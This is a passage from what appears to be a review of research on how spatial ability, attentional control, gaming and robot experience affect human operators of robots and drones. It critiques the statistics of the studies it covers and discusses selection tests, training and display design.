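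A correlation can easily be significant in one condition and not in another even when the underlying relationship is the same in both, so these results do not show that the help made spatial ability irrelevant. In the robot-arm experiment, a difference as large as that between 0.48 and 0.27 would occur about one time in three even if the headset had no effect on the relationship. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to test the interaction directly. Chien and colleagues write in their abstract that the image queue helped people with low spatial ability in particular, but the correlations of −0.41 and −0.35 are nearly the same, and they report that the queue also made people with high ability more accurate.

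The convoy experiment is better evidence because it tested the interaction. Even there, the gap may have narrowed partly because the stronger half did worse. The two halves were the same size, so their scores in the semi-autonomous mission must average to the overall 76.0%. If the stronger half had stayed at 84.0%, the weaker half would have risen from 57.4% to 68.0%, and the gap would have shrunk from about 27 points to 16. It could have shrunk further only if the stronger half's awareness had declined. In target detection, the stronger half clearly did worse when RoboLeader also planned the routes, and its decline was larger than the weaker half's improvement.

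Wright and colleagues suspect that skilled operators lost interest once the agent did so much. The result could also be due to chance, since each half had 15 people, or to the interruption of having to judge RoboLeader's proposals. An employer gains nothing if the gap closes because the best operators get worse. It is more useful to compare how each group performs with and without the agent. By that measure, the semi-autonomous version was the better choice for target detection, since it helped both halves.

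Automation probably narrows the gap somewhat, especially when it takes over the spatial step itself or leaves slower operators enough time to do it. RoboLeader gave them that time by managing the spacing. A display could take over the spatial step by calculating each target's direction and drawing it on the map, and an operator's sense of direction should then matter much less for marking targets. It would matter again if the robot's compass failed and markers appeared on the wrong side of the street, because the operator would have to notice that the picture and the map didn't match.

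## How much do attention and experience with technology matter?

An operator with excellent spatial ability can still miss a target by looking at the wrong screen. Someone who watches four robots, or fires a tank's gun while running a robot, has to keep deciding where to look next. Operators differ in how well they do this and in how much experience they have with games, computers and robots.

An operator uses attentional control to switch tasks when an alert about one robot interrupts work on another. Sustained attention, or vigilance, is the ability to keep watching when little happens, as in forty minutes of video from an empty street. Attention to detail is the ability to notice small things, such as a wire under a pile of rubbish. Someone might switch quickly between robots but lose focus during a quiet patrol, so a test of one ability can't replace a test of another. The Army experiments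 described here measured only attentional control, in busy missions of 15 to 30 minutes, so they give little evidence about long, quiet shifts.

### A questionnaire and three quick tests

The Army researchers used a questionnaire that Derryberry and Reed published in 2002. They describe it as having 21 items, but the copy printed in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) has 20. People rate statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another" on a four-point scale from "almost never" to "always". Some items concern focusing despite noise, hunger or stray thoughts, and others concern switching. None covers watching a quiet screen for a long time or spotting small details.

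The questionnaire has an internal reliability of 0.88, which means that people answer its items consistently, although their assessments of themselves can still be wrong. Derryberry and Reed found that high scorers were better at resisting interference in a laboratory test. Chen (2009) acknowledges in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* that the link with performance on several tasks at once was weaker.

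A performance test avoids relying on people's opinions of themselves. In the Stroop test, people see a colour word such as "blue" printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Researchers traditionally subtract the response time when word and colour match from the response time when they conflict. This works well for showing that conflict slows people down, but badly for ranking individuals, because nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount and the subtraction leaves mostly noise. If the two response times vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is:

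reliability of difference = (average reliability of the two times − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation)

Two response times with a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80 therefore give a difference with a reliability of only 0.50.

Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and measurement of attention control*, used tests that don't subtract one condition's score from another's. In Stroop Squared, people see a coloured word and choose the answer whose meaning matches that colour, ignoring the colours of the answers. In Flanker Squared, they look at the outer arrows in a row and choose the answer whose middle arrow points the same way. In Simon Squared, they report an arrow's direction, regardless of which side of the screen it is on. The score for each test is the number of right answers minus wrong ones in 90 seconds, so it depends on speed as well as accuracy.

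In two studies with more than 600 people in total, the three tests had an average internal reliability of 0.95, and scores from separate sessions correlated at 0.67. Together, the tests accounted for 75% of the variation in multitasking ability. This figure comes from a statistical model that removes measurement error, so an employer testing applicants should expect weaker predictions. The scores also correlated strongly with general processing speed, which is unsurprising because the tests are timed.

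Researchers also disagree about whether attentional control is one ability. Burgoyne and colleagues found that their three tests largely measured something in common. But *Reliability and Convergence of Conflict Effects* reports that 582 people's results on the Stroop, Flanker and Simon tasks were only weakly correlated across tasks, even though each task was reliable enough. This suggests several narrower abilities. *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control* adds that every such task draws on a mixture of processes. An operator who scores well on one test may therefore be average at the kind of switching the job requires.

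### The new tests among Navy robot operators

Schrom, Sparks and colleagues (2025) gave the three Squared tests to 65 US Navy operators of underwater robots before a five-day exercise. The operators planned missions, sent out the robots and then searched the data for mines, a step that takes vigilance and attention to detail as well as attentional control. Those with higher combined test scores had fewer search errors counted against them (r = −0.34).

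But instructors recorded only three such errors in the whole exercise, and they recorded them for platoons, not individuals. The researchers counted each error against every platoon member who was awake at the time. When they accounted for which of the six platoons people were in, attentional control no longer had a significant effect. People with higher Simon Squared scores also had more planning errors counted against them (r = 0.30), which better attention is unlikely to explain. The exercise therefore provides hardly any evidence that the tests can identify better robot operators.

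### A gunner, a robot and an unreliable aid

Chen and Terrence used the questionnaire to test whether attentional control affects how people use an unreliable aid. Twenty-four students, 20 of them men, played a tank gunner who was also in charge of a distant robot. They had to shoot hostile people near the tank, report civilians, search for targets through the robot's camera and answer a spoken question every 33 seconds. The aid signalled the direction of hostile people with a dot on the screen and a vibrating belt, but did not signal civilians.

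Twelve students had a false-alarm-prone aid and twelve had a miss-prone one. Both were right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%, but they gave very different amounts of help:

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Target present, alert | 10 | 2 |
| Target present, no alert | 0 | 8 |
| No target, alert | 8 | 0 |
| No target, no alert | 2 | 10 |

The students each did three 15-minute missions. In one, they only watched the robot's video. In another, the robot drove itself, but they also had to examine still images and mark targets on a map. In the third, they steered the robot with a joystick. Average workload was 61, 70 and 78, respectively. As in the Army's earlier gunner experiments, students spotted the most threats near the tank when they only watched the robot's video.

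Averaged over the missions, students with the false-alarm-prone aid found 66% of hostile people and 36% of civilians, while those with the miss-prone aid found 55% of hostile people and 49% of civilians. Chen and Terrence report no significant overall difference between the aids in finding hostile people. But when they split the students by their questionnaire scores, those with low attentional control did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, and those with high attentional control did better with the miss-prone aid. This interaction was significant (F(1,16) = 7.358, p ≈ 0.015). The same pattern appeared in the search through the robot's camera (F(1,16) = 4.801, p ≈ 0.04).

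Chen and Terrence also report a significant interaction between attentional control and type of aid in the number of civilians found. Students high in attentional control found more civilians with the miss-prone aid, while the others found about the same number with either aid. But the reported F value is 3.602, and with these sample sizes it would have to be about 4.49 to be significant at the 5% level. Unless the printed figure is a mistake, the p-value is about 0.08 and the interaction is not significant at that level.

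### Did people lean on the aid or on themselves?

Chen and Terrence suggest that students low in attentional control depended on the aid because they struggled to do everything at once. They followed its alerts (high compliance), which worked well when it announced every target. They also took its silence to mean there was no target (high reliance), which was a mistake when it missed eight targets out of ten. Students high in attentional control trusted their own ability to juggle the tasks, so they were low in both compliance and reliance. They searched for themselves when the aid missed targets, but ignored too many alerts when it gave false alarms.

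This would fit earlier work by Lee and Moray, who found that people tend to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the machine. It would also help explain why experiments disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm, since their participants may have differed in attentional control. But the two groups of students rated their trust in the aid about equally, and Chen and Terrence did not measure self-confidence separately. Ignoring alerts should also have left students more time for the robot, but those high in attentional control found fewer targets through its camera when their aid was prone to false alarms.

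The questionnaire may have measured confidence rather than ability, since it relied on students' own reports of, for example, how easily they could alternate between two tasks. If so, confident students ignored the aid and less confident ones followed it, whatever their actual attentional control. Chen and Terrence recommended that future research add a performance test alongside the questionnaire, which could distinguish between these explanations.

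The alerts may also have worked as reminders. The false-alarm-prone aid gave 18 alerts per mission, each prompting the student to turn from the robot back to the area around the tank, while the miss-prone aid gave only two. People who are bad at switching would benefit most from such prompts, even when some were false. In an earlier experiment with 20 students, an aid that was always right also appeared to narrow the gap between people with high and low attentional control. But reminders are probably not the whole explanation, because they should also have helped the students low in attentional control notice more civilians, and these students didn't notice more with the false-alarm-prone aid.

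Chance is a plausible alternative to all of these explanations. Dividing 24 people by aid and attentional control leaves about six in each group. The F values have 16 error degrees of freedom, which fits an analysis that also split people by spatial ability. That would leave about three people in each of eight groups. A few capable students who happened to be in the same group would probably do well at several tasks, so the similar results for the gun and the robot are not independent confirmation.

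### RoboLeader makes mistakes too

A later experiment, published by Chen and Barnes in 2012 and reprinted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), tested the idea with RoboLeader. Forty people from the Orlando area supervised four robots while looking for insurgents, changing routes, watching four gauges and answering spoken questions. Each of four groups of ten used a different version of RoboLeader, which was prone to either false alarms or misses and was either 60% or 90% reliable. Each person did two half-hour missions, one of which had hundreds of armed friendly soldiers among the civilians.

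In the false-alarm-prone versions, RoboLeader handled all five events that required a new route, but it also proposed four unnecessary changes at 60% reliability and one at 90%. In the miss-prone versions, it handled two of ten such events at 60% reliability and eight at 90%. The reliability percentages also count the times RoboLeader correctly proposed no change, so a miss-prone version with 60% reliability could leave the operator to deal with 80% of the events that required a new route.

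With the miss-prone RoboLeader, people low in attentional control again did worse than those high in it across the tasks as a whole. At 60% reliability, the low group made 60% of the necessary route changes and the high group made 73%, while at 90% reliability both groups made 76%. With the false-alarm-prone RoboLeader, the two groups did not differ significantly, whereas in the gunner experiment false alarms seemed to put people high in attentional control at a disadvantage.

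Chen and Barnes think this is because false alarms were easier to check. The gunner's view and the robot's controls were on separate monitors, whereas the RoboLeader operators had everything on one screen. A real event also put a coloured square on the map, so an operator could dismiss a false proposal after a glance. This explanation is plausible and matches other evidence that people keep responding to alerts when checking takes little effort. But the two experiments also used different tasks and kinds of aid, and neither tested the effect of checking effort separately.

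People using the miss-prone RoboLeader had to keep scanning the map for new squares. They answered more of the situation awareness questions correctly, probably because they looked at the map more, but they found only about 59% of insurgents, compared with 84% for people using the false-alarm-prone version. They also had twice as many events to look out for, so RoboLeader's misses may not explain the whole difference.

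Chen and Barnes found that, with the miss-prone version of RoboLeader, people low in attentional control did worse across the different tasks. If they had chosen to save effort by leaving the routes to RoboLeader, they should have done better at something else. The lack of any such gain suggests that they struggled to keep up with the scanning rather than decided to depend on the agent, which weakens the explanation based on confidence. Trust ratings again did not differ significantly between people high and low in attentional control.

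Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had already described this experiment in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, emphasising that attentional control mattered most for the gauges and spoken questions. The two publications therefore count as one piece of evidence. Together, this experiment and the gunner experiment make a reasonable case that people low in attentional control suffer more when an aid misses a lot. Only the gunner experiment supports the claim that people high in attentional control suffer more from false alarms.

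### Do video games make better operators?

Frequent players of video games often did better in the RoboLeader experiments, especially in situation awareness, which means keeping track of what was going on. In the first experiment, with 30 people, they had better awareness than infrequent players when RoboLeader helped them, but not without it. They also reported a lower workload. In the 2011 follow-up with the moving truck, frequent players again had better awareness. In the experiment with the unreliable RoboLeader, they responded faster to the gauges and did better on the tasks combined, but their advantage in awareness was not significant (p = 0.076).

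In *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control*, Chen, Quinn and colleagues (2013) report that people who often played action games had better awareness in a convoy mission. This appears to be the same experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, so the two accounts count as one result. Chen and Barnes also cite a 2010 US Air Force study in which frequent players did better than infrequent players at drone tasks, and sometimes as well as experienced pilots.

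These experiments compared people who had chosen to play games with people who had not, so they can't show whether playing made anyone a better operator. Games could plausibly train useful skills, since many require players to follow several moving objects and react quickly. But people who already have fast reactions and a good visual memory may also enjoy games more and so play more. This self-selection would produce the same results even if playing had no effect. To show that games help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to play or do something else for some weeks, then compare them as operators.

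There is even less evidence about general computer familiarity. Chen and Terrence asked their participants how often they used a mouse, joystick or touch screen, and whether they could program, but reported no results for these questions. Nearly all their participants would have used computers regularly as students, so the experiment could hardly show how inexperience with computers affects an operator.

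### Earlier robot experience and ten minutes of practice

Practice and self-selection are easier to tell apart when the same people repeat a task. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2026), in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination*, had 18 pairs of people control three simulated robots through headsets that showed a miniature map. Each pair searched for ten tags in an office and ten in a hospital, with ten minutes for each search. The partners stood together and could talk during one search and were in separate rooms during the other, and the researchers varied the order.

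People who had steered a robot remotely before found an average of 4.87 tags over both trials, compared with 2.69 for those who had not (p = 0.006). Pairs found 3.28 tags in their first trial and 4.89 in their second, an increase of 49% (p = 0.040). Self-selection can't explain this increase, because the same people did both trials, and an easier building or mode is unlikely to explain it, because the order varied.

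Experienced participants found 1.09 more tags per trial than novices, and participants overall averaged 0.81 more tags in the second trial than in the first. The gain after one ten-minute trial was therefore about three-quarters as large as the gap associated with earlier experience. Novices might catch up fairly quickly, but the study was too short to show this.

Self-selection may explain part of the gap, since people who have already steered robots are probably interested in them. Partners also shared one set of tags, so each tag an experienced person found left one fewer for a novice partner. Comparing whole pairs avoids this problem. Pairs with at least one experienced member found an average of 8.87 tags, compared with 4.67 for pairs of novices. However, the reported averages imply that only three pairs consisted entirely of novices, which is far too few for a dependable comparison.

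Training lasted until both partners felt confident, and its length was unrelated to how much people had previously used headsets like the one used in the study (ρ = 0.01, where ρ is a rank correlation). People with more experience of controllers, remote steering and supervising several robots tended to need less training. None of these three correlations was significant by itself, but the correlation with a combined score was (ρ = −0.48). Adekoya and colleagues apparently chose these three kinds of experience because they showed the strongest trends, so the combined correlation would probably be weaker in a new sample.

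### When expertise made no difference

Experience may help less when the difficult part of a job is doing two things at once. Roy, Peretz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for gender, age & proficiency*, had 172 people solve logic puzzles while assembling Lego pieces for two robot arms. One robot returned for a piece 30 seconds after its last handover and the other after 60. Whenever a robot had to wait, the clock for the 15-minute session ran two to six times faster, so neglecting the robots left less time for the puzzles.

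Among the 137 university students, 69 counted as experts because they had solved such puzzles before and had worked with these robots for at least five hours, though they had never done both tasks together. Experts and novices did not differ significantly in puzzles solved (p = 0.406), pieces handed over (p = 0.160) or the time they kept the robots waiting (p = 0.942). The groups were large enough to detect a moderate difference but not a small one.

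Roy and colleagues conclude that the novices made up for their lack of skill by dividing their attention better, but the researchers did not measure attention. Nobody did the puzzles without the robots either, so the experts may never have been much better at the puzzles. The result does show that this amount of experience with the separate tasks helped little when people combined them. This is compatible with the headset study, where experienced people had an advantage but had already practised something close to the task itself.

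The 35 adolescents, aged 13 and 14, solved more puzzles than the university students (3.51 against 2.82) but kept the robots waiting longer (387 seconds against 340). They came from a project to encourage young people to accept technology, so they may not be typical of their age. Roy and colleagues infer that working faster at the puzzles harms coordination with the robots. Across all participants, however, those who solved more puzzles kept the robots waiting less (r = −0.28). The accelerating clock would produce some of this correlation, but the result does not support a general trade-off between puzzle speed and coordination.

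### Is it gender or experience?

Women in the study handed over more pieces than men (9.47 vs. 8.16) and kept the robots waiting for less time (326 vs. 371 seconds), while solving about as many puzzles. Roy and colleagues take this as support for adapting production lines and robot behaviour to workers' gender.

Differences in experience alone can lead men and women to perform differently. Suppose 60% of the men in an experiment and 20% of the women play games often, and frequent players find two more targets than the other participants. The men will then find 0.8 more targets on average (40% of 2), even if gender has no effect. Researchers who leave gaming out of their analysis would attribute this difference to gender. If the task instead required a skill that more of the women had practised, the same mistake would make women appear better at it because of their gender.

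Roy and colleagues did not measure gaming or cognitive ability, so they can't rule this out. Experience with the puzzles and robots is an unlikely explanation, because experts and novices kept the robots waiting for almost the same time. But the men and women may have differed in other experience, such as jobs that involve frequent interruptions, or in how important they considered the warning about the clock. Most of the military studies included too few women to settle the question. Chen and Terrence had four among their 24 participants, and Schrom and colleagues had three among 65.

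Even if the difference is real, gender is a poor guide to how an individual will perform. If waiting times are normally distributed within each group, the averages and spreads that Roy and colleagues report imply that a randomly chosen man would keep the robots waiting less than a randomly chosen woman about 30% of the time. A robot could measure its partner's response time directly instead of estimating it from gender.

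## Should operators be selected, trained or given different displays?

When operators differ in spatial ability, attention or experience, an employer can choose applicants who score well on tests, train its current operators, or change the display so that the differences matter less. The best choice depends partly on how far we can trust experiments with only 20 to 40 participants.

### What can 30 people show?

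Suppose people with high spatial ability really do outperform others by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized difference. A researcher compares 15 people from each group. The difference between the two averages will stray from the true value by luck, and its standard error is the typical size of that error. In units of one standard deviation:

standard error = √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.37

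With groups of this size, an observed difference has to be about 0.75 standard deviations, or 2.05 standard errors, to be significant at the 5% level. The true difference is only 0.5 standard deviations, so the result is significant only if the observed difference is larger than the true one by chance. This happens in about 26% of such experiments, a percentage called the experiment's statistical power. To raise it to 80%, the usual target, the researcher would need about 64 people in each group.

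Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. In this example, a result can be significant only if it overstates the true difference by about half or more. Moreau, Kirk and Waldie (2016) add in *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* that a significant result from a low-powered experiment is less likely to be genuine. If one in five of the effects that researchers look for is real, 100 experiments with 26% power will detect about 5 of the 20 real effects and produce 4 false positives, so nearly half of the significant results will be false.

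Detecting an interaction takes even more participants. Suppose spatial ability makes a difference of half a standard deviation with an old display and none with a new one. A researcher who gives each display to different people needs about 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Testing everyone with both displays reduces this to about 130, if people's scores with the two displays correlate at 0.5. The convoy experiment with RoboLeader had 30 participants.

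Median splits waste data, which are already scarce. *Checking assumptions*, a 2026 article on how health researchers analyse sex and gender, reports that when two measures correlate at 0.4, splitting one of them at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. A study of 30 participants would then have about as much power as a study of 19 without the split. Cutting scores into categories can also make an interaction appear where none exists, according to *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*.

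Testing many effects at once makes false positives more likely. Even if none of the convoy experiment's 16 possible interactions were real, the experiment would have a 56% chance of producing at least one significant result, assuming independent tests. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* describes a study that made 90 comparisons and found five significant differences, about as many as chance would produce.

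### Choosing people with tests

Studies of selection are larger, mainly because armed forces test thousands of would-be pilots. About 6,000 people a year take the US Navy's selection tests, and the Navy trains about 1,100 pilots. Coyne, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing*, examined whether the Navy's spatial and attention tests still work.

Researchers gave a 90-minute series of tests to 307 naval flight students (58 of them women) who had passed the official test battery but had not begun flight training. One test, repeated exactly from that battery, resembles the car-park test in the convoy experiment, but students are given the name of a car park and must work out where it will appear in the aircraft's camera view. In another test, students saw the view from a cockpit and chose the picture of an aircraft tilted and turned to match. In a third,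 they compared a map with a rotated aerial view of the same terrain to work out the direction of travel.

The researchers then compared the scores with the students' later training results:

| Spatial test | Ground-school grade | First flights | Primary flight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit view, laboratory | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Terrain, laboratory | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Car parks, laboratory | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
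| Car parks, official battery | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

Every laboratory correlation was significant except the 0.15, but none of the official-test correlations was. The last column includes only 163 students. Students' laboratory scores on the car-park test were also unrelated to their official scores on it (r = 0.03). The battery as a whole still predicted training results, with its academic score correlating at 0.47 with ground-school grades and its flying score at 0.26 with primary training.

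Coyne and colleagues think practice ruined the official test. It has only 48 questions, one for each combination of 12 headings and four car parks, and applicants can rehearse all of them with unofficial apps. They can also use arithmetic instead of spatial thinking. If the aircraft is heading 120 degrees and the target is the southern car park, at 180 degrees, the difference of 60 degrees puts it at two o'clock. Some applicants use scrap paper, which the laboratory did not allow for. Most students took the laboratory tests more than a year after the official ones and may have forgotten the tricks by then.

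This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure how much anyone had practised. They had expected the laboratory version to fail too, since every student had already seen the test. Selection may also have contributed, because the Navy had rejected many low scorers, leaving students who were more alike. But even if selection had halved the spread of official scores, a correlation of 0.50 with the laboratory version would have fallen only to about 0.28.

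A new test may not solve the problem for long. The Navy added the terrain test to its battery in September 2023, and a practice version appeared in an unofficial app within three weeks. The terrain test may stay useful longer, because the app uses different maps and nobody has found a way to solve the test with arithmetic. The Navy would have to test people who have practised it to find out. The laboratory tests of attentional control also predicted some training results, but applicants could copy and rehearse those tests just as easily.

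The closest equivalent for drone operators is *Selection of Norwegian police drone operators* (2023), which reports on 129 police officers who applied for a drone course. They were tested on logical reasoning, short-term visual memory, spatial orientation, picking out what matters (attentional selection), and staying focused over time. Only spatial orientation and attentional selection helped to predict both measures of drone performance once the other tests were taken into account. The paper recommends studying untrained people, which makes sense because a test taken after training can't separate aptitude from what the course taught.

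### What drone operators have in common

Another way to design a selection test is to find out how current operators differ from other people. For *The FOUND questionnaire*, Cesari, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in jobs such as robotic surgery, crane operation and drone piloting, and turned their comments into a questionnaire that now has 22 items. They gave it to 34 drone operators and compared their answers with those of 300 Italians recruited online.

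The operators scored one standard deviation higher on perception and action, which includes how well people think they orient themselves in space. They also scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on group-oriented values and 0.55 lower on stress management. Their empathy scores were about the same.

These differences, including the operators' difficulty coping with stress, probably don't show what makes someone a good operator, because the comparison mixes several things together. Flying drones may improve people's sense of direction, or at least their confidence in it, and the job may be stressful. The operators were also older (41 on average, compared with 32), and 30 of the 34 were men, while half of the comparison group were women. They had volunteered after seeing announcements in specialist journals, so they were probably unusually keen.

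Cesari and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire study has no data on how well anyone flew, so good and bad operators could have given the same answers. To show that a trait helps, researchers would have to measure it before training and follow everyone admitted, including those who later fail.

Comparing experts with beginners has the same weakness. *Differences in spatial cognitive performance and cognitive load* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 80 pilots with 80 student pilots who had never flown. Flying may have improved the pilots' spatial skills, but flight schools may also have screened out people who lacked them.

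### Who loses out?

Even with a useful test, employers will reject many people who would have done well. The best spatial test in the Navy study correlated at 0.35 with primary training results. If an employer used a test with that correlation to reject the lower-scoring half of its applicants, about 39% of those rejected would have performed better than the average applicant. These rejections matter less when there are six good applicants for every place than when an employer is struggling to fill a shift.

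A strict cut-off can also turn a modest difference between groups into a large difference in who gets hired. Suppose a test admits the top 20% of one group, and another group scores half a standard deviation lower on average, perhaps because fewer of its members have had relevant practice. About 9% of the second group would pass. But if test scores correlate with job performance at 0.35, the difference in scores would predict a difference in performance of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

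Unofficial practice apps also make the test less fair, because they help people who know about them and have time to use them. Employers can reduce this advantage by giving every applicant the same practice material. They can then check whether the test still predicts performance among people who have used that material. They can also use scores to decide how much training someone needs rather than whether to hire them.

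### Training with an aid that later disappears

*Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a spatial skill using a better display. Eighty-one novices stood in a virtual submarine and looked at a sonar plot that showed another ship's compass bearing over time. They had to point to where the ship was now and where it had been 20 seconds earlier, which required allowing for their own submarine's heading.

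Everyone did 40 baseline trials, 40 training trials and 40 final test trials. During training, 41 of them also saw the plot as a transparent band around their heads, turned so that the ship's trace appeared in the ship's real direction. The other 40 trained with only the ordinary plot. Nobody had the band in the final test.

When the submarine was not heading roughly north, people with the band were about 20 degrees more accurate during training than those without it. Once the band disappeared, they were about 14 degrees less accurate. They had been told to use the band to learn how to read the plot, but many apparently just followed it.

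Eye tracking supports this. The researchers split the participants who had trained with the band into two halves by how much they had looked towards the ordinary plot during training. In the final test, the half that had looked at it more did as well as people who had trained without the band, while the other half did much worse. But the participants chose where to look, so those who looked at the plot more may simply have been more motivated.

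The analysis also left out people who did no better than chance during training, which removed 13 of the 40 without the band but only three of the 41 with it. The remaining people without the band may therefore have been more capable to begin with, which would exaggerate the band's harm. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in mental rotation or baseline accuracy, but with 27 and 38 people, they had only an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

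The experiment gives trainers a good reason to test trainees without their aids before sending them out. Trainers could also have trainees answer from the ordinary display first and then show them the aid as feedback, although the experiment did not include this. Regular gamers were no more likely than other people to do better than chance during training, so gaming experience is a poor reason to shorten a course like this.

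Employers can overestimate what a course has achieved if they give it to the people with the lowest test scores. People who score very low on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, because part of the first result was bad luck. If scores on two occasions correlate at 0.7, people who start 1.5 standard deviations below average will average 1.05 below it the second time, even if the course taught them nothing. Comparing them with a group that had equally low scores and took no course would show how much of the improvement came from the course.

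Skills learned in training also fade. *I think, therefore I hit*, an article on pilots and drone operators, notes that people usually retain motor skills for years but lose cognitive skills much faster. An operator trained to convert camera views into map positions may need regular refresher training, especially if the display normally does the conversion.

### Significant here, not significant there

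The sonar researchers make a common statistical mistake when they compare the band to a forklift, which makes strength irrelevant to lifting. They base the comparison on the finding that mental rotation scores predicted accuracy among all 65 people (r = 0.32) but not significantly among the 38 with the band (r = 0.20).

The two correlations don't show that the band made spatial ability irrelevant. With 38 people, a correlation of 0.33 is significant and one of 0.31 is not, although they are nearly the same. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.13 to 0.49, which easily includes 0.32. The comparison is also muddled because the 38 people are among the 65, and the two correlations come from different phases of the experiment.

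*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that researchers should test the difference between two effects directly. If the true correlations in two separate groups were 0.32 and 0.20, a study would need about 950 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the sonar experiment, a direct test showed that the band's effect on accuracy depended significantly on the submarine's heading. This is good evidence that the band helped most when the plot and the person were facing different ways, but it is still unknown whether the band made spatial ability unimportant.

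### Displays that face the same way as the operator

A display that reduces the spatial reasoning operators have to do can help all of them, without anyone measuring their spatial ability. A track-up map, which turns with the robot, does this for one robot at a time. *Aligning visual imagery to the operator improves geospatial situation awareness* (Bell, Howard and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with a periscope that shows the whole horizon on one screen.

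The screen divided the horizon into four strips. The best of four layouts put things ahead of the operator at the top and things behind at the bottom, and its left and right matched the operator's own. In another, the strips followed the clockwise sweep of an old-fashioned periscope. Eighty-three novices each used one layout while facing the front, the right-hand side and the back of a mock submarine, and pushed a joystick in the direction of each ship they saw. The analysis covered 76 novices.

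People's median response time was 1.00 seconds when the best layout matched the way they were facing. When they faced another way and the layout stayed the same, the median rose to 1.36 seconds, only slightly faster than the 1.40 seconds for a deliberately jumbled layout. People took 1.36 seconds with the clockwise layout even when its top strip matched the way they were facing. They were slightly more accurate with aligned displays, although nearly everyone made very few errors.

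Saving a third of a second is valuable to a submarine crew that wants to lower its periscope quickly, but makes little difference to someone who spends half a minute checking a robot's video. It matters more to robot operators that a good layout loses its advantage when it faces the wrong way. With four robots heading in four directions, a map that matches one robot will mislead an operator who has just switched to another. The map could turn automatically with each switch, but the operator might then lose track of where the robots are relative to each other. A fixed map that shows which way each camera is pointing avoids this, but requires some mental rotation.

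In the periscope experiment, people who scored higher on either of two tests of spatial ability still responded faster across all the displays, with correlations of about −0.4 between score and response time. Their scores were not significantly related to their speed in a simple reaction task, so the advantage seems to come from spatial skill rather than general speed.

### Touch and sound

Operators already have a lot to look at, so a display could convey some information through another sense. In *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people, mostly novices, supervised a self-flying drone over a virtual Manhattan and pressed a button whenever the wind changed. Each person tried four versions of the interface. One had a panel with numbers and arrows, and another added pictures of the wind. A third replaced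 the panel with a vest that vibrated on the side the wind was coming from, more strongly in stronger wind. The last combined the panel, the pictures and the vest.

| | Panel | Panel and pictures | Vest only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time (seconds) | 3.23 | 2.61 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| Share of reports scored as correct | 17% | 24% | 22% | 43% |

People responded significantly faster with everything combined than with the panel or the vest alone. No other difference in response time was significant, so the step-by-step improvement across the table is less certain than it looks.

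The accuracy figures are less impressive than the response times. The wind changed about every 20 seconds, and a report counted as correct if it came within four seconds of a change. Someone pressing the button at random would be right about 20% of the time, so only the combined version was clearly better than guessing. But the scoring may have been too harsh, because buildings altered the wind around the drone, and people who correctly reported a local gust would have been marked wrong if the citywide wind had not changed.

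The vest alone also seems to have caused a higher mental load than any other version, according to an index based on pupil size, eye movements and blinking, although people rated it as less mentally demanding than the panel. Sun and colleagues suggest that people had to work out what each vibration meant, and that the pictures made this easier. But no version combined the vest with only the panel, so we can't tell whether the pictures were necessary. The experiment also didn't measure whether a vest that vibrates continuously becomes annoying during a full shift.

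Sound could also direct attention, for example with a tone that seems to come from the target's direction. The simulator had no wind sounds, and Sun and colleagues leave directional audio to future research. In Lathan and Tracey's earlier maze experiment, combinations of visual, sound and vibration feedback made no significant difference on average. Designers who want to add sound should test it in the real workplace, where radios and engines may drown it out.

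### Should a display adapt to its user?

A display could also change to suit each person, for instance by adding vibration when an operator seems overloaded. This is only worthwhile if one display is better for some people and worse for others. If everybody works faster with an aligned view, the employer should give it to everybody. Small experiments are particularly bad at detecting whether a display's effect differs between people in this way.

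Sun and colleagues propose interfaces that respond to mental load, but their interface did not adapt. Their load index would also need changes before it could control an adaptive display. They expressed each person's load as a percentage of that person's highest value in the whole experiment, and in real work that value wouldn't be available until the shift ended. Pupils also respond to light, so they had to correct for the brightness of the scene. If a change in brightness were mistaken for mental strain, an adaptive display might hide information just when the operator needed it.

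Gaze tracking might be more useful in training. In the sonar experiment, people who hardly looked at the ordinary plot did badly once the band was gone, so a training program could detect this and remind them to look. An experiment would have to test whether the reminder improves their results, since looking at the plot may only be a sign of motivation.

All of this requires personal data. The drone experiment recorded people's eyes 90 times a second. From such records over months of shifts, an employer could learn who daydreams, who is tired and perhaps who is ill. Staff may reasonably fear that data collected to adjust a screen will be used in performance reviews. An employer can limit the risk by processing the data on the headset, deleting it after each shift and keeping it away from managers.

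The simplest kind of personalisation is to let operators choose between a fixed and a turning map, or switch the vibration off, which requires no monitoring. Preferences are an imperfect guide, as shown by the conflict between the load index and people's own ratings of the vest. Operators would have a better basis for choosing if they briefly tried each setting on the real task and were scored for speed and errors.

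### Which response suits which job?

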